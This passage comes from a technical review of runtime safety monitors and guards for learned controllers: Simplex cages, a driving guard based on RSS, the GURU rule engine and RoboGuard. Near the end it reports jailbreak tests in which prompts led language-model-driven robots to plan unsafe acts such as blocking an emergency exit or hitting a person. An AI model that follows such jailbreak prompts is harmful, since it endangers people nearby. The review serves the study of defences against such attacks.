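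These times follow from the task schedule. Nesti and colleagues did not crash Linux in their tests, and they timed the steps of a switch but not the whole switch. The decision took at most 3.5 µs, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the next cycle.

The network's timing margin is much smaller. Sending the state to the rich domain, running the network and returning its answer took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms in 10,000 measurements. The slowest answer came only 24 µs before the 4 ms deadline, and 10,000 cycles cover just 40 seconds of balancing. In a longer run, Linux would probably miss some deadlines. The fallback can take over when that happens, but each takeover interrupts the learned controller.

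### States from which the fallback can recover

A network can also output a bad command on time. To catch this, the monitor has to check whether the fallback controller could still recover the system. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its target.

In this invented example, a robot follows a straight path at 1 m/s and must stay within 1 m of it. Its state consists of its distance e to the left of the path, in metres, and its heading θ away from the path, in radians. It drifts sideways at about θ metres per second. The fallback turns it back towards the path at e + θ radians per second.

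Engineers look for a quantity that always falls while the fallback is in control, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For this robot, one such quantity is:

V = 1.2e² + 0.8eθ + 0.8θ²

Under the fallback, V falls at a rate of 0.8(e² + θ²), so it keeps falling until the robot is back on the path. The states with V below 1 form an ellipse that just fits between the two 1 m limits. A robot inside the ellipse can't leave it under the fallback, because V would have to rise.

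| Distance from path | Heading | V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.5 rad (29°) towards the path | 0.51 | Learned controller continues |
| 0.7 m | Parallel to the path | 0.59 | Learned controller continues |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 rad (29°) away from the path | 1.07 | Fallback takes over |

Unlike a limit on distance alone, the ellipse distinguishes the three states, but it is conservative. In the last case, the fallback could start a little later, since it would turn the robot around about 0.8 m from the path.

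The pendulum has four variables, so its region is a four-dimensional ellipsoid. Nesti and colleagues call their equivalent of V the instability index. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. In the test they plot, a push unbalanced the pole, the fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed control. They do not report how many pushes they tried.

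They tested the ellipsoid by simulating states along its edge and varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered from every state they sampled, but sampling can't rule out failure from a state in between.

More seriously, the monitor checks the current state, not the state that the next command would produce. A single bad command could therefore push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, but they left this out because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Calculating the index takes less than 0.4 µs, so a simple prediction would probably have fitted in the available time.

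### A rover with speed limits

The rover drives a 20 m course with two turns, along a corridor about 2 m wide. Ten times a second, the safe domain reduces a lidar scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45° to each side. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulated corridors, uses these distances to set the rover's speed and turn rate.

It is hard to write equations for everything that might appear in a corridor, so the rover has three safety zones instead of a region of attraction. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until a person releases it.

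Nesti and colleagues first drove the rover towards a wall with commands close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle, in which the rover covers 10 cm at its usual 1 m/s. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands. The monitor slowed the rover in the turns and near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

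Communication between the domains added very little delay. A message to the rich domain and back took 10 µs or less in over 99% of 10,000 trials. The full exchange, including the network's calculation, met the 100 ms deadline in all 3,000 measurements.

The justification for the size of the side zones is less convincing. The researchers made these zones smaller than the front zone because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a narrow corridor. They argue that this is safe because the network never commands more than 1 m/s. But that limit is in the untrusted domain, and their simulated attack removed it. The rover avoided the walls in that run, but the safe domain would need to enforce the limit for the safety argument to be sound.

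The rover's safe domain is also less simple than the pendulum's. It runs a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux with the robotics software ROS 2, which provides ready-made drivers for the lidar and motors. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, which is worrying because this domain is supposed to be dependable. The network and the monitor use the same lidar data. In the journal version, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (2026), they report no false alarms or missed hazards on the rover but recommend adding a check for sensor faults.

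### Regions assembled while the robot drives

The robot in the invented example followed a straight path. On a bend, a robot to the left of the path has more room to recover if the path curves left, towards the robot, than if it curves right. An ellipse that has to work for every bend must therefore be small, so the fallback will often take over too early.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, October 2026) adapts the region to the path ahead. A program does most of the computation in advance. It divides the possible states into cells and the possible bends into ranges of curvature. For each combination, it calculates everywhere the robot could go under the fallback. It marks the cell as safe if the robot always stays within 1 m of the path and reaches a small ellipse where recovery is certain. Otherwise, it splits the cell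 and tries again, up to a limit. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

During the drive, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot will meet while it recovers, then keeps only the cells that are safe for all of them. This is a quick lookup, and on a left-hand bend the results for sharp right-hand bends no longer shrink the safe region.

The design can also use several fallbacks. Jäger and colleagues used a slow one that recovers from more states and a fast one that usually recovers sooner. The learned controller can continue as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted next state. In simulation, using both gave the learned controller only slightly more freedom. The pair took over at an average of 0.44 m from the path, compared with 0.41 m for the slow fallback alone and 0.39 m for the fast one alone.

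The safety calculation had to predict further ahead on the real robot than in simulation. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety calculation, predicting one 50 ms step ahead kept every run within 1 m of the path, even when the researchers reversed the steering commands for three seconds. With a one-step prediction, the real robot strayed more than 11 m from the path. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With a prediction of 0.5 s, the two fallbacks together still let the robot exceed the 1 m limit three times in 43 takeovers. With 0.75 s, it stayed within 0.7 m.

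The researchers then used a 0.6 s prediction to guard a neural network that had learned from a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within about 0.4 m of the path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the prediction time by trial and error rather than deriving it from the proof.

The monitor's decision took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms cycle. Jäger and colleagues have not yet explained why the worst case was so much slower. Such a delay would exceed the pendulum's 4 ms cycle.

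### What the two domains still share

Even with separate cores, one domain can slow the other down. The cores share a cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. If Linux fills the cache, the monitor has to fetch its data from the slower main memory, where it may also have to wait for other requests to finish.

Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, measured this effect on a chip from the same family as Nesti's, with a different hypervisor. An image-processing program took 4.37 ms when it ran alone and 9.83 ms when a second virtual machine kept writing to memory from the other three cores.

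CLARE can divide the cache so that neither domain can displace the other's data, although each then has less cache. It can also limit how many times each domain accesses memory in a given period, which stops Linux from monopolising the memory. The cores still compete for other parts they share. *H-MBR* (2025) lists the system buses and the interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to the cores.

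The pendulum's monitor could tolerate this kind of slowdown, because its decision takes a few microseconds out of a 2 ms cycle. A monitor that simulates a long recovery in every cycle would have much less time to spare.

Isolation doesn't help if the chip overheats or loses power, because the monitor and the fallback stop along with the network. An external watchdog could still cut the motor power, which would stop a rover safely but make a drone fall. A drone would need a second computer with its own power supply, which adds back the weight the single-chip design was meant to save.

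The hypervisor is another possible source of common-cause failure. One wrong entry in a memory table could let Linux overwrite the monitor. The hypervisor therefore needs an integrity level at least as high as the monitor's. This level is more realistic for the hypervisor than for Linux because the hypervisor is much smaller, but engineers can't rely on its documentation alone. Mignerey and colleagues found that the default scheduler in ACRN, an open-source hypervisor, lacked a mechanism described in the documentation for running urgent work early.

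Their survey examined open-source projects, and CLARE was not among them. Nesti and colleagues did not test faults in the hypervisor. They disclose in the journal version that three of the seven researchers have a financial interest in Accelerat. An independent team could test the isolation more severely by crashing Linux, overloading the memory and corrupting the hypervisor's settings while the pendulum is balancing.

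## Driving rules that correct an end-to-end driving network

Nesti's rover only had to keep its distance from walls and obstacles. A car in a city must also stop at red lights, give way to pedestrians and slow down before sharp turns. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety cage with rules for such situations. The cage guards TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving network, meaning a single trained system that turns camera, lidar and radar data into driving commands.

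The network's parameters are frozen after training. The cage, which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call a guard, consists of five written rules, a simple model of how a car turns and a small optimisation, none of which learns. The guard changes the network's command by the smallest amount that satisfies the rules, rather than handing control to a separate fallback.

### From the scene to a corrected command

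A command consists of two numbers. The first, u, runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The second, s, sets the steering and also runs from −1 to 1. The guard goes through three stages in each control step:

1. It reads the network's proposed command and four descriptions of the scene: the detected objects, a map of the surroundings from above, the radar readings and the path that the network plans to follow.
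2. Each rule calculates a limit on u or s.
3. The guard moves the command to the nearest one that satisfies all the limits.

| Rule | When it applies | Effect on the command |
|---|---|---|
| Collision on the planned path | An obstacle lies on the path that the network plans to follow | Blocks the throttle, then brakes if the gap becomes unsafe |
| Speed limit | The car is too fast for a city street | Reduces the throttle, then brakes mildly |
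| Red light | The light is red and the car is running out of room to stop | Brakes towards a full stop |
| Pedestrian right of way | A pedestrian is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it | Brakes early |
| Steering stability | A steering command is too sharp for the current speed | Reduces the steering |

For a red light, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop:

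v_stop = √(2ad)

Here a is the assumed deceleration and d is the distance to the stop line, minus a buffer. The limit on u is (v_stop − v) / v_comfort, clipped to between −1 and 1, where v is the car's current speed and v_comfort is a constant that sets how sharply the guard reacts. Suppose v is 10 m/s, d is 8 m, a is 4 m/s² and v_comfort is 5 m/s. The safe speed v_stop is √(2 × 4 × 8) = 8 m/s, so the limit on u is (8 − 10) / 5 = −0.4.

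The steering limit comes from the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. A car's sideways acceleration in a turn grows with the square of its speed, so the permitted steering shrinks accordingly:

s_max = AL / (kv²)

A is the largest permitted sideways acceleration, L is the distance between the axles, and k converts the steering command into a wheel angle. With A = 4 m/s², L = 3 m and k = 0.6, the limit on the steering command is 0.2 at 10 m/s and 0.05 at 20 m/s. The limit has a fixed minimum so that the car can still steer at high speed.

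The last stage solves this problem:

x* = the x in C that minimises ½‖x − x₀‖²

The network proposes the command x₀ = [u₀, s₀], and C is the set of commands that satisfy every limit. The command sent to the car, x*, is the projection of x₀ onto C. Under the example limits, a proposed throttle of 0.3 and steering command of 0.1 become −0.4 and 0.1, while 0.3 and 0.35 become −0.4 and 0.2. A proposal that already satisfies every limit passes through unchanged.

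These five rules make the optimisation very simple. Each rule limits only u or only s, so C is a rectangle, and the guard could find the nearest command by clamping u and s separately. This is the same clamp as in the first section, except that its limits depend on the road.

The optimisation would matter if a rule connected braking with steering. Such a rule could be useful because both use the same tyre grip. Braking at 7 m/s² while turning at 4 m/s² requires √(7² + 4²) ≈ 8.1 m/s² of grip. On a road that provides only 8 m/s², the car could skid even if it stayed within the separate limits on braking and steering.

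The safety of the red-light rule also depends on how engineers set its constants, although Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the corrections as "safe by construction". In the example, the car needs to brake at 6.25 m/s² to stop within 8 m, while the first correction requires only 40% of full braking. The rule requires harder braking as the car gets closer, but if full braking gives 8 m/s², the car would still overshoot by about 3 m, and the buffer would have to cover that distance.

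### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The collision rule takes its stopping margin from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

They start from the observation that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. This is an interpretation of the legal duty of care. The model formalises five rules:

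- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe distance like the one that Yan and colleagues calculate, with the car in front braking as hard as it reasonably can. RSS also assumes that the car behind accelerates until its response time ρ has passed and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap is:

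d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. During the response time, the rear car accelerates at no more than a_acc, and it then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A short proof shows that it never hits the front car. The response begins as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, and the formula ensures that it can finish without a collision. Afterwards, the gap is safe or the car is stationary, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The car therefore only has to check the current gap, however long the journey is. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks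 mathematical proofs about moving machines, to confirm that the cars do not collide.

If several cars are nearby, RSS calculates the response to each one separately and applies the strictest. This keeps the calculation quick in heavy traffic.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f, so a larger b_f is safer, but it also increases the required gap. In the earlier example with two cars at 25 m/s, the gap would grow from 36 m to 75 m if the rear car had to assume the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may expect from one another.

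### The guard's stopping margin

The guard uses a simpler version of the RSS formula:

d_safe = v² / (2a) − v_o² / (2a_o) + vδ

Here v and a are the car's own speed and deceleration, v_o and a_o are the obstacle's, and δ is the delay before the brakes act. Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², the car ahead travels at 5 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², and the delay is 0.3 s. The car then needs a gap of 18.75 − 1.56 + 4.5 ≈ 21.7 m. If the gap is only 15 m, the highest speed that satisfies the formula is 12.4 m/s, so the guard brakes.

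The simplified formula leaves out acceleration during the 0.3 s delay. If the car were still accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, the full RSS formula would require 23.3 m. The omission is partly justified because the guard blocks the throttle whenever an obstacle is on the path and not clearly pulling away, but a car can keep accelerating briefly after the throttle command changes.

For oncoming traffic, the guard uses the closing speed instead of the car's own speed and ignores any braking by the other car. At 15 m/s towards a car coming at 10 m/s, it requires a gap of 59.6 m. RSS assumes that both cars brake, and requires about 35 m if both manage 6 m/s² after 0.3 s without accelerating first. The guard is more cautious, but no gap is large enough if the oncoming driver never brakes, because the stopped car is still in the way.

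The guard applies its margin only to obstacles inside a corridor around the network's planned path. If it used a fixed box straight ahead, it would brake for parked cars and oncoming traffic on bends. When the planned path swerves around an obstacle, the corridor narrows so that the guard doesn't block the manoeuvre.

Two channels detect obstacles. One adds radar speeds to the network's camera detections. The other uses radar alone and reacts to solid objects without classifying them. The guard applies the stricter of the two channels' limits and briefly keeps an obstacle in memory after it disappears from the data.

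### 100 pairs of simulated routes

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built it to test whether driving networks can handle scenes absent from their training. The routes average 219 m and form 100 pairs. The routes in a pair share the same location and traffic, but one has a familiar hazard and the other an unfamiliar version of it. For example, an animal may cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or hay bales may block the road.

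The car drove each route with three random seeds. The driving score measures progress along the route, with deductions for infractions. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without a serious infraction. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is always closer to the lower of the two.

| | Familiar scenes: network alone | Familiar scenes: with guard | Unfamiliar scenes: network alone | Unfamiliar scenes: with guard |
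|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Combined score | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

On unfamiliar scenes, the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. Collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. Over three runs of the same 100 routes, that is 10, 22 and 4 fewer drives with a collision. The drop of 22 is fairly convincing, but the drop of 4 could easily be chance. Because the routes were repeated, the 300 drives are not independent tests.

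The guard made the car slower. The share of routes with a minimum-speed infraction rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. Fail2Drive uses the scoring method of Bench2Drive, an older set of test routes, and that method ignores the minimum-speed penalty. As a result, 81.3% of drives could succeed even though 92.0% were too slow, and slow driving affects the scores only when it leads to a timeout or another failure.

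The guard also did some harm on familiar roads, lowering the success rate on Bench2Drive from 99.0% to 94.8% and making failures about five times as common. With a loss of 4.2 points on familiar roads and a gain of 10.6 on unfamiliar ones, the guard raises the overall success rate only if more than 28% of drives are on unfamiliar roads. With the smaller loss on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, that threshold is about 9%. A lower success rate may still be worth accepting if collisions fall, because a car that times out has not hurt anyone.

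### How far the results go

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded network themselves but took the unguarded network's scores from Fail2Drive's public leaderboard. Although the parameters and test rules were the same, differences in computers or simulator settings could account for part of the change in scores. They could easily have avoided this problem by running both versions side by side.

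Gerstenecker and colleagues tested only in simulation and do not claim that their results transfer directly to real roads. Real radar may produce more false reflections than simulated radar, and the guard brakes based on radar readings alone.

A more basic problem is that most of the rules, like the stop-sign rule in the first section, rely on the network they are supposed to correct. The red-light rule uses the network's map and, if that fails, its object detector. The collision rule's corridor also comes from the network, so if the network plans a bad path, a real obstacle can fall outside the corridor. Only the radar channel can find an obstacle that the network has missed, but it shares its sensor with the network, as the geometric detector does.

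The rules can still help, because networks often fail after detecting the hazard. Gerstenecker and colleagues show that TransFuser++, an earlier version of the network the rules guard, detected a vehicle blocking the road and then planned to drive into it at full speed. They also tested PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the true position of every object from the simulator, and its combined score still fell by 25% on unfamiliar scenes.

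A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true data lost less than 2% on the same scenes, which suggests that written rules transfer well to new situations when their inputs are correct. However, the test favored this driver because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle their new scenes.

The radar channel matters most when the network misinterprets the scene. In one type of test scene, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road on it. The four best learned models in the original tests scored close to 100 on the familiar version and zero on this one. TransFuser++ failed too, although it had lidar data that showed a solid surface. In an example from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the guard detects such a wall by radar and brakes.

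The guard can only slow the car or reduce its steering, so it can't produce a safe path that the network didn't propose. In another example, the network steers into the oncoming lane and the guard stops the car there. The simulator records a timeout instead of a collision, which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues treat as the better outcome. They suggest that tests should count cautious stops separately from crashes. This makes sense for a car waiting at a blocked road, but on a real road a car that stops in the oncoming lane is still in danger. The fifth RSS rule would require it to steer back if it could do so safely.

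### Safety layers in production cars

Several companies pair a learned driving model with a separate safety layer, but rarely explain in their public documents how much of that layer consists of fixed rules.

The clearest example in a car on sale is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driving software NVIDIA supplies. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, by Kani, an NVIDIA employee, describes the software as an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack". The CLA received the best overall score of any car that Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety programme, tested in 2025. That score also covers passenger protection in a crash, so it doesn't show what the classical software contributes.

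NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* applies the same approach to driverless cars, pairing the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. According to text on the website Self Driving Cars 360, apparently from NVIDIA, the safety functions are "deterministic, rule-based" and include automatic emergency braking.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the company's robotaxis that verifies each path the learned model generates. The model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which the layer can use in its checks.

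In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added that the layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. But it calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. Waymo therefore seems to enforce fixed limits with partly learned software, which is harder to verify than five written rules. Neither post reports how often the layer intervenes. Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that result is for the whole system.

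Mobileye has promoted RSS as a safety layer of this kind. Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, show RSS checking an AI-based planner in a doer/checker design. Mobileye also lists a Chinese industry standard that uses RSS to define minimum safe distances. The company's driverless system, Mobileye Drive, is at an earlier stage than Waymo's, at least in Germany, where Mobileye (2026) reports that it accounts for more than 60% of valid permits for testing highly automated cars.

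### The case for a single network

Tesla takes the opposite approach and argues against relying on hand-written rules. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, explained why in an October 2025 post, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). An index page for his later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), describes FSD, Tesla's driving system, as one end-to-end network that uses only cameras, and reports that Tesla's robotaxis operate in Austin without a safety driver. This doesn't rule out a conventional check between the network and the brakes.

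Part of the argument is that human judgement is hard to write down. Teslarati reports Elluswamy's example of a car that can either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. A person would weigh the size of the puddle against the view of the road ahead. A strict rule against entering the oncoming lane would rule out the sensible choice, and adding enough exceptions would make the rule long and hard to check. Tesla instead lets the network learn such judgements from human driving.

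Elluswamy also objects to separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes him as calling the interface between them "ill-defined". A list of objects passed from one module to the next may leave out something that matters, such as whether an animal at the roadside is about to move. In a single network, training can adjust every stage together, from the sensor data to the steering.

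For Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, cost is another reason. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that one general network can adapt quickly to many applications, so the company does not have to build a new one for each. Rules tuned to one car's brakes or one country's traffic laws would need more work for each new market.

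Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) that a purely end-to-end system, in which a single network does the driving, could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. He said that even the best models still make things up, and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again. Axios points out that Waymo benefits if regulators adopt its standards, since newer rivals would have to meet them.

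More driving won't settle the disagreement soon. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the count would have to restart after each change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that.

Tesla's objections apply more strongly to a planner made of rules than to a guard that leaves most decisions to the network. The five rules of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues would still let a car drive around the puddle, because none forbids entering an empty oncoming lane. But even this small guard needed a special case for planned detours, and it made the car slower on most routes.

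## A rule engine between a language-model agent and its tools

The guard on the driving network only has to correct two numbers, one for throttle and braking and one for steering. A language-model agent can act in many more ways. It is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, for example to edit a file, start a simulation or move a robot. A safety cage for such an agent has to check each call before the tool carries it out.

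*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from the US company MSBAI that automates engineering work, such as simulating the airflow around an aircraft or screening satellites for possible collisions. The system divides the work among many narrow agents, some of them learned, which propose and rank actions. A rules engine checks every action with serious consequences, and a physics solver or another established program confirms the result.

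Language models have a small role in this design. They mainly translate a person's request into structured data and help people review evidence, though some also operate visualisation software. In many other agents, a language model does the planning, restricted only by instructions in its prompt or by review from a second model, which may share its blind spots. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that telling a model to take care is not enough, and that something outside the model must be able to veto its proposals.

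### Rules as typed records

GURU's agents exchange records in a shared format. An action record names an operation, its target and its settings. A constraint record limits something, for example to a range of values, and a rule record pairs conditions with effects. Records can give the type, unit and source of each value. In this invented example, an engineer has asked for a simulation of a training aircraft at Mach 0.8 and 45,000 feet, and a language model has written the record:

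```
action:    run_simulation
aircraft:  trainer_7
mach:      0.8
altitude:  45000 m     (source: user request)
```

The model has copied the number but changed the unit. The correct altitude is about 13,700 m. Before the simulation starts, the rules engine compares the record with its rules:

| Type of rule | Invented rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | A mesh exists for this aircraft | Pass |
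| Unit | The altitude has a unit of length | Pass |
| Range | The altitude is between 0 and 20,000 m | Fail |
| Solver requirement | The mesh has no inside-out cells | Pass |

A mesh divides the air around the aircraft into small cells, and the solver calculates the flow in each. GURU scores every mesh with more than 30 fixed formulas, and the solver runs only if the scores meet set thresholds.

The range rule stops this simulation. But if the engineer had asked for 10,000 feet and the model had written 10,000 m, no rule would have stopped it, and the solver would have simulated the aircraft at more than three times the intended altitude.

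Some rules can each be satisfied alone but not together. Suppose one rule requires the mesh on a 60 m² aircraft surface to consist of squares no wider than 2 mm, and another limits the mesh to 10 million squares. Covering the surface with 2 mm squares would take 15 million of them, and staying within the limit would require squares about 2.45 mm wide. For such cases, GURU uses a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions together, or proves that none exist.

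A record may also contain learned data, such as a list of numbers that represents the meaning of an ambiguous phrase. Agents use these numbers to find similar records, but the rule engine never counts them or confidence scores as evidence that an action is valid. In one case, a learned model gave a simulation a 90% chance of success, and the solver then failed to reach a solution.

### One command at the gate

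When an action breaks a rule, GURU blocks it, demotes it, starts a fallback or refers it to a person, depending on how severe the rule is. The paper's most demanding design, a controller for a nuclear reactor of about 100 kW, includes all four responses. Cylinders called control drums surround the reactor's core. Most of each drum reflects neutrons back into the core, but one sector absorbs them, so turning the drums speeds up or slows down the chain reaction.

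Suppose a learned controller proposes turning the drums by 10° to raise the power. GURU first compares the controller's predictions with live measurements. To use invented temperatures, if the controller predicted 700 °C for the fuel and the sensors measure 730 °C, the prediction is off by 30 °C. If the tolerance is 20 °C, GURU demotes the proposal, which can then no longer be sent to the drums.

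If the prediction is close enough, a simplified physics model simulates about 100 variations of the command. The simulated reactivity, fuel temperature and several other quantities must stay within hard limits. For example, if the fuel would reach 1,240 °C and the limit is 1,200 °C, the gate blocks the command, however highly the controller ranked it. A conventional protection system then takes over, and GURU alerts the human supervisor.

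Blocking the command might be enough when the reactor is steady. During a fast change in power, leaving the drums where they are could also be dangerous, which may explain why the design adds a fallback. But a controller that often proposes bad commands would keep triggering the protection system.

This gate exists only as a design. Grosvenor and colleagues have built a prototype controller with simplified physics, but they list the gate as a research target.

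Grosvenor and colleagues' simulations of aircraft teams illustrate the risk of leaving a requirement out of the rules. The rules reject a tactic if too few aircraft are active or the radio links are too poor, but they don't require the aircraft to stay apart. The motion controller only penalises aircraft for getting too close, and progress towards the target can outweigh that penalty. Between two stages of training, the share of successful runs rose from 56.1% to 69.5%, while the share with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The researchers acknowledge that separation needs to become a hard, independently checked limit, which would probably reverse some of the gain in successful runs.

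### A test with the rules switched off

The main evidence for the value of GURU's rules is an ablation, a test that removes one component and measures the difference. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid intelligence systems for reliable automation*, ran it on an earlier version of the system. The task was to choose nine settings for a program that builds meshes around 312 aircraft surfaces. The main score was the share of the surface where the mesh was fine enough to capture the boundary layer, the thin layer of air that the surface slows down. They averaged the results of three runs of each experiment.

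| | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Surface with a fine enough mesh | 98% | 85% |
| Failed meshes | 2% | 10% |

In a second task, which was to detect satellite manoeuvres, removing the rules lowered the F1 score from 0.98 to 0.94. F1 combines missed events and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

The rules clearly helped, but this is weak evidence for a safety gate because the test involved no dangerous actions. A bad mesh wastes computing time or makes a simulation inaccurate. The 2025 paper also describes the rules as setting mesh goals that the learned agents then tried to meet, so some of the benefit may have come from steering the agents towards good settings rather than from stopping bad ones. To evaluate the gate, researchers would need to count the harmful actions it blocked, the harmful ones it missed and the harmless ones it refused.

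The ablation results are also inconsistent in places. One table lists a drop of 23 percentage points from removing the automated model selection, and another lists the same drop from removing a different learned component. This could be a coincidence or a labelling mistake. The paper's discussion credits the rules with cutting mesh failures by 86 points, but that is the improvement from the whole system. The ablation shows a difference of 8 points.

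Grosvenor and colleagues cautioned in 2026 that the ablation used an earlier mesh generator, which they have since replaced, and that they have not repeated it on the current system. They therefore treat it as evidence about the architecture rather than a measurement of the current workflow. With the new generator and learned settings, 74 of 100 simulations reached a solution, compared with under 1% before. They did not test this version without the rules, and outsiders cannot easily do so because the software is proprietary.

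### RoboGuard writes its rules for each scene

GURU's rules work best where engineers can list the relevant quantities in advance, which is harder for a robot that moves through unfamiliar buildings. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes a system that enforces temporal-logic constraints on robots directed by language models, but such methods usually need a person to list the constraints beforehand. The rule "do not harm anyone" would need a different list of constraints in a kitchen, a workshop and a car park.

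*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write its rules. This model is separate from the one that plans the robot's actions. It receives a few general safety rules, a description of what the robot can do, and a map of the areas and objects found so far. It never receives the user's instructions, so those instructions can't make it drop a rule.

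Suppose the map shows a corridor, an office and a laboratory with a laser in use, and one rule is to avoid hazardous areas. The second model reasons through the rule step by step and writes a formula, using the "always" operator from the drone rules:

□ ¬goto(laboratory)

Under the formula, the robot must never go to the laboratory. An ordinary program converts the formula into a state machine, which here has two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken". The program then runs the planned actions through the machine in order. If the plan is to visit the corridor and then the laboratory, the first action leaves the machine in "rule kept" and the second moves it to "rule broken", which it can't leave. RoboGuard rejects the plan before the robot moves and replaces it with the safety formula.

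Everything after the formula is written is a fixed procedure with no learned parts. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its result always satisfies the formula, whatever the planning model proposed. The proof does not cover the earlier steps of building the map and translating the rules. If the second model had left out the laboratory, the procedure would have approved the plan without contradicting the proof.

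Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. The prompts asked the robot to do things like block an emergency exit or collide with a person. In simulation, the strongest attack produced unsafe plans in over 92% of attempts without RoboGuard and under 3% with it. When attackers could also see RoboGuard's internal data, about 5% of attempts succeeded. In a smaller test on a real wheeled robot, every such attack worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it.

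RoboGuard also allowed all the harmless tasks, but there were only ten kinds, such as finding an object or inspecting a safe area. Ten kinds are too few to estimate how often it would refuse reasonable requests in daily use.

The remaining failures came from missing or incorrect formulas. For example, the second model sometimes had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, although the enforcement procedure stayed the same. RoboGuard's safety therefore depends heavily on how well a language model translates rules into formulas.

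### Turning words and scenes into defined terms

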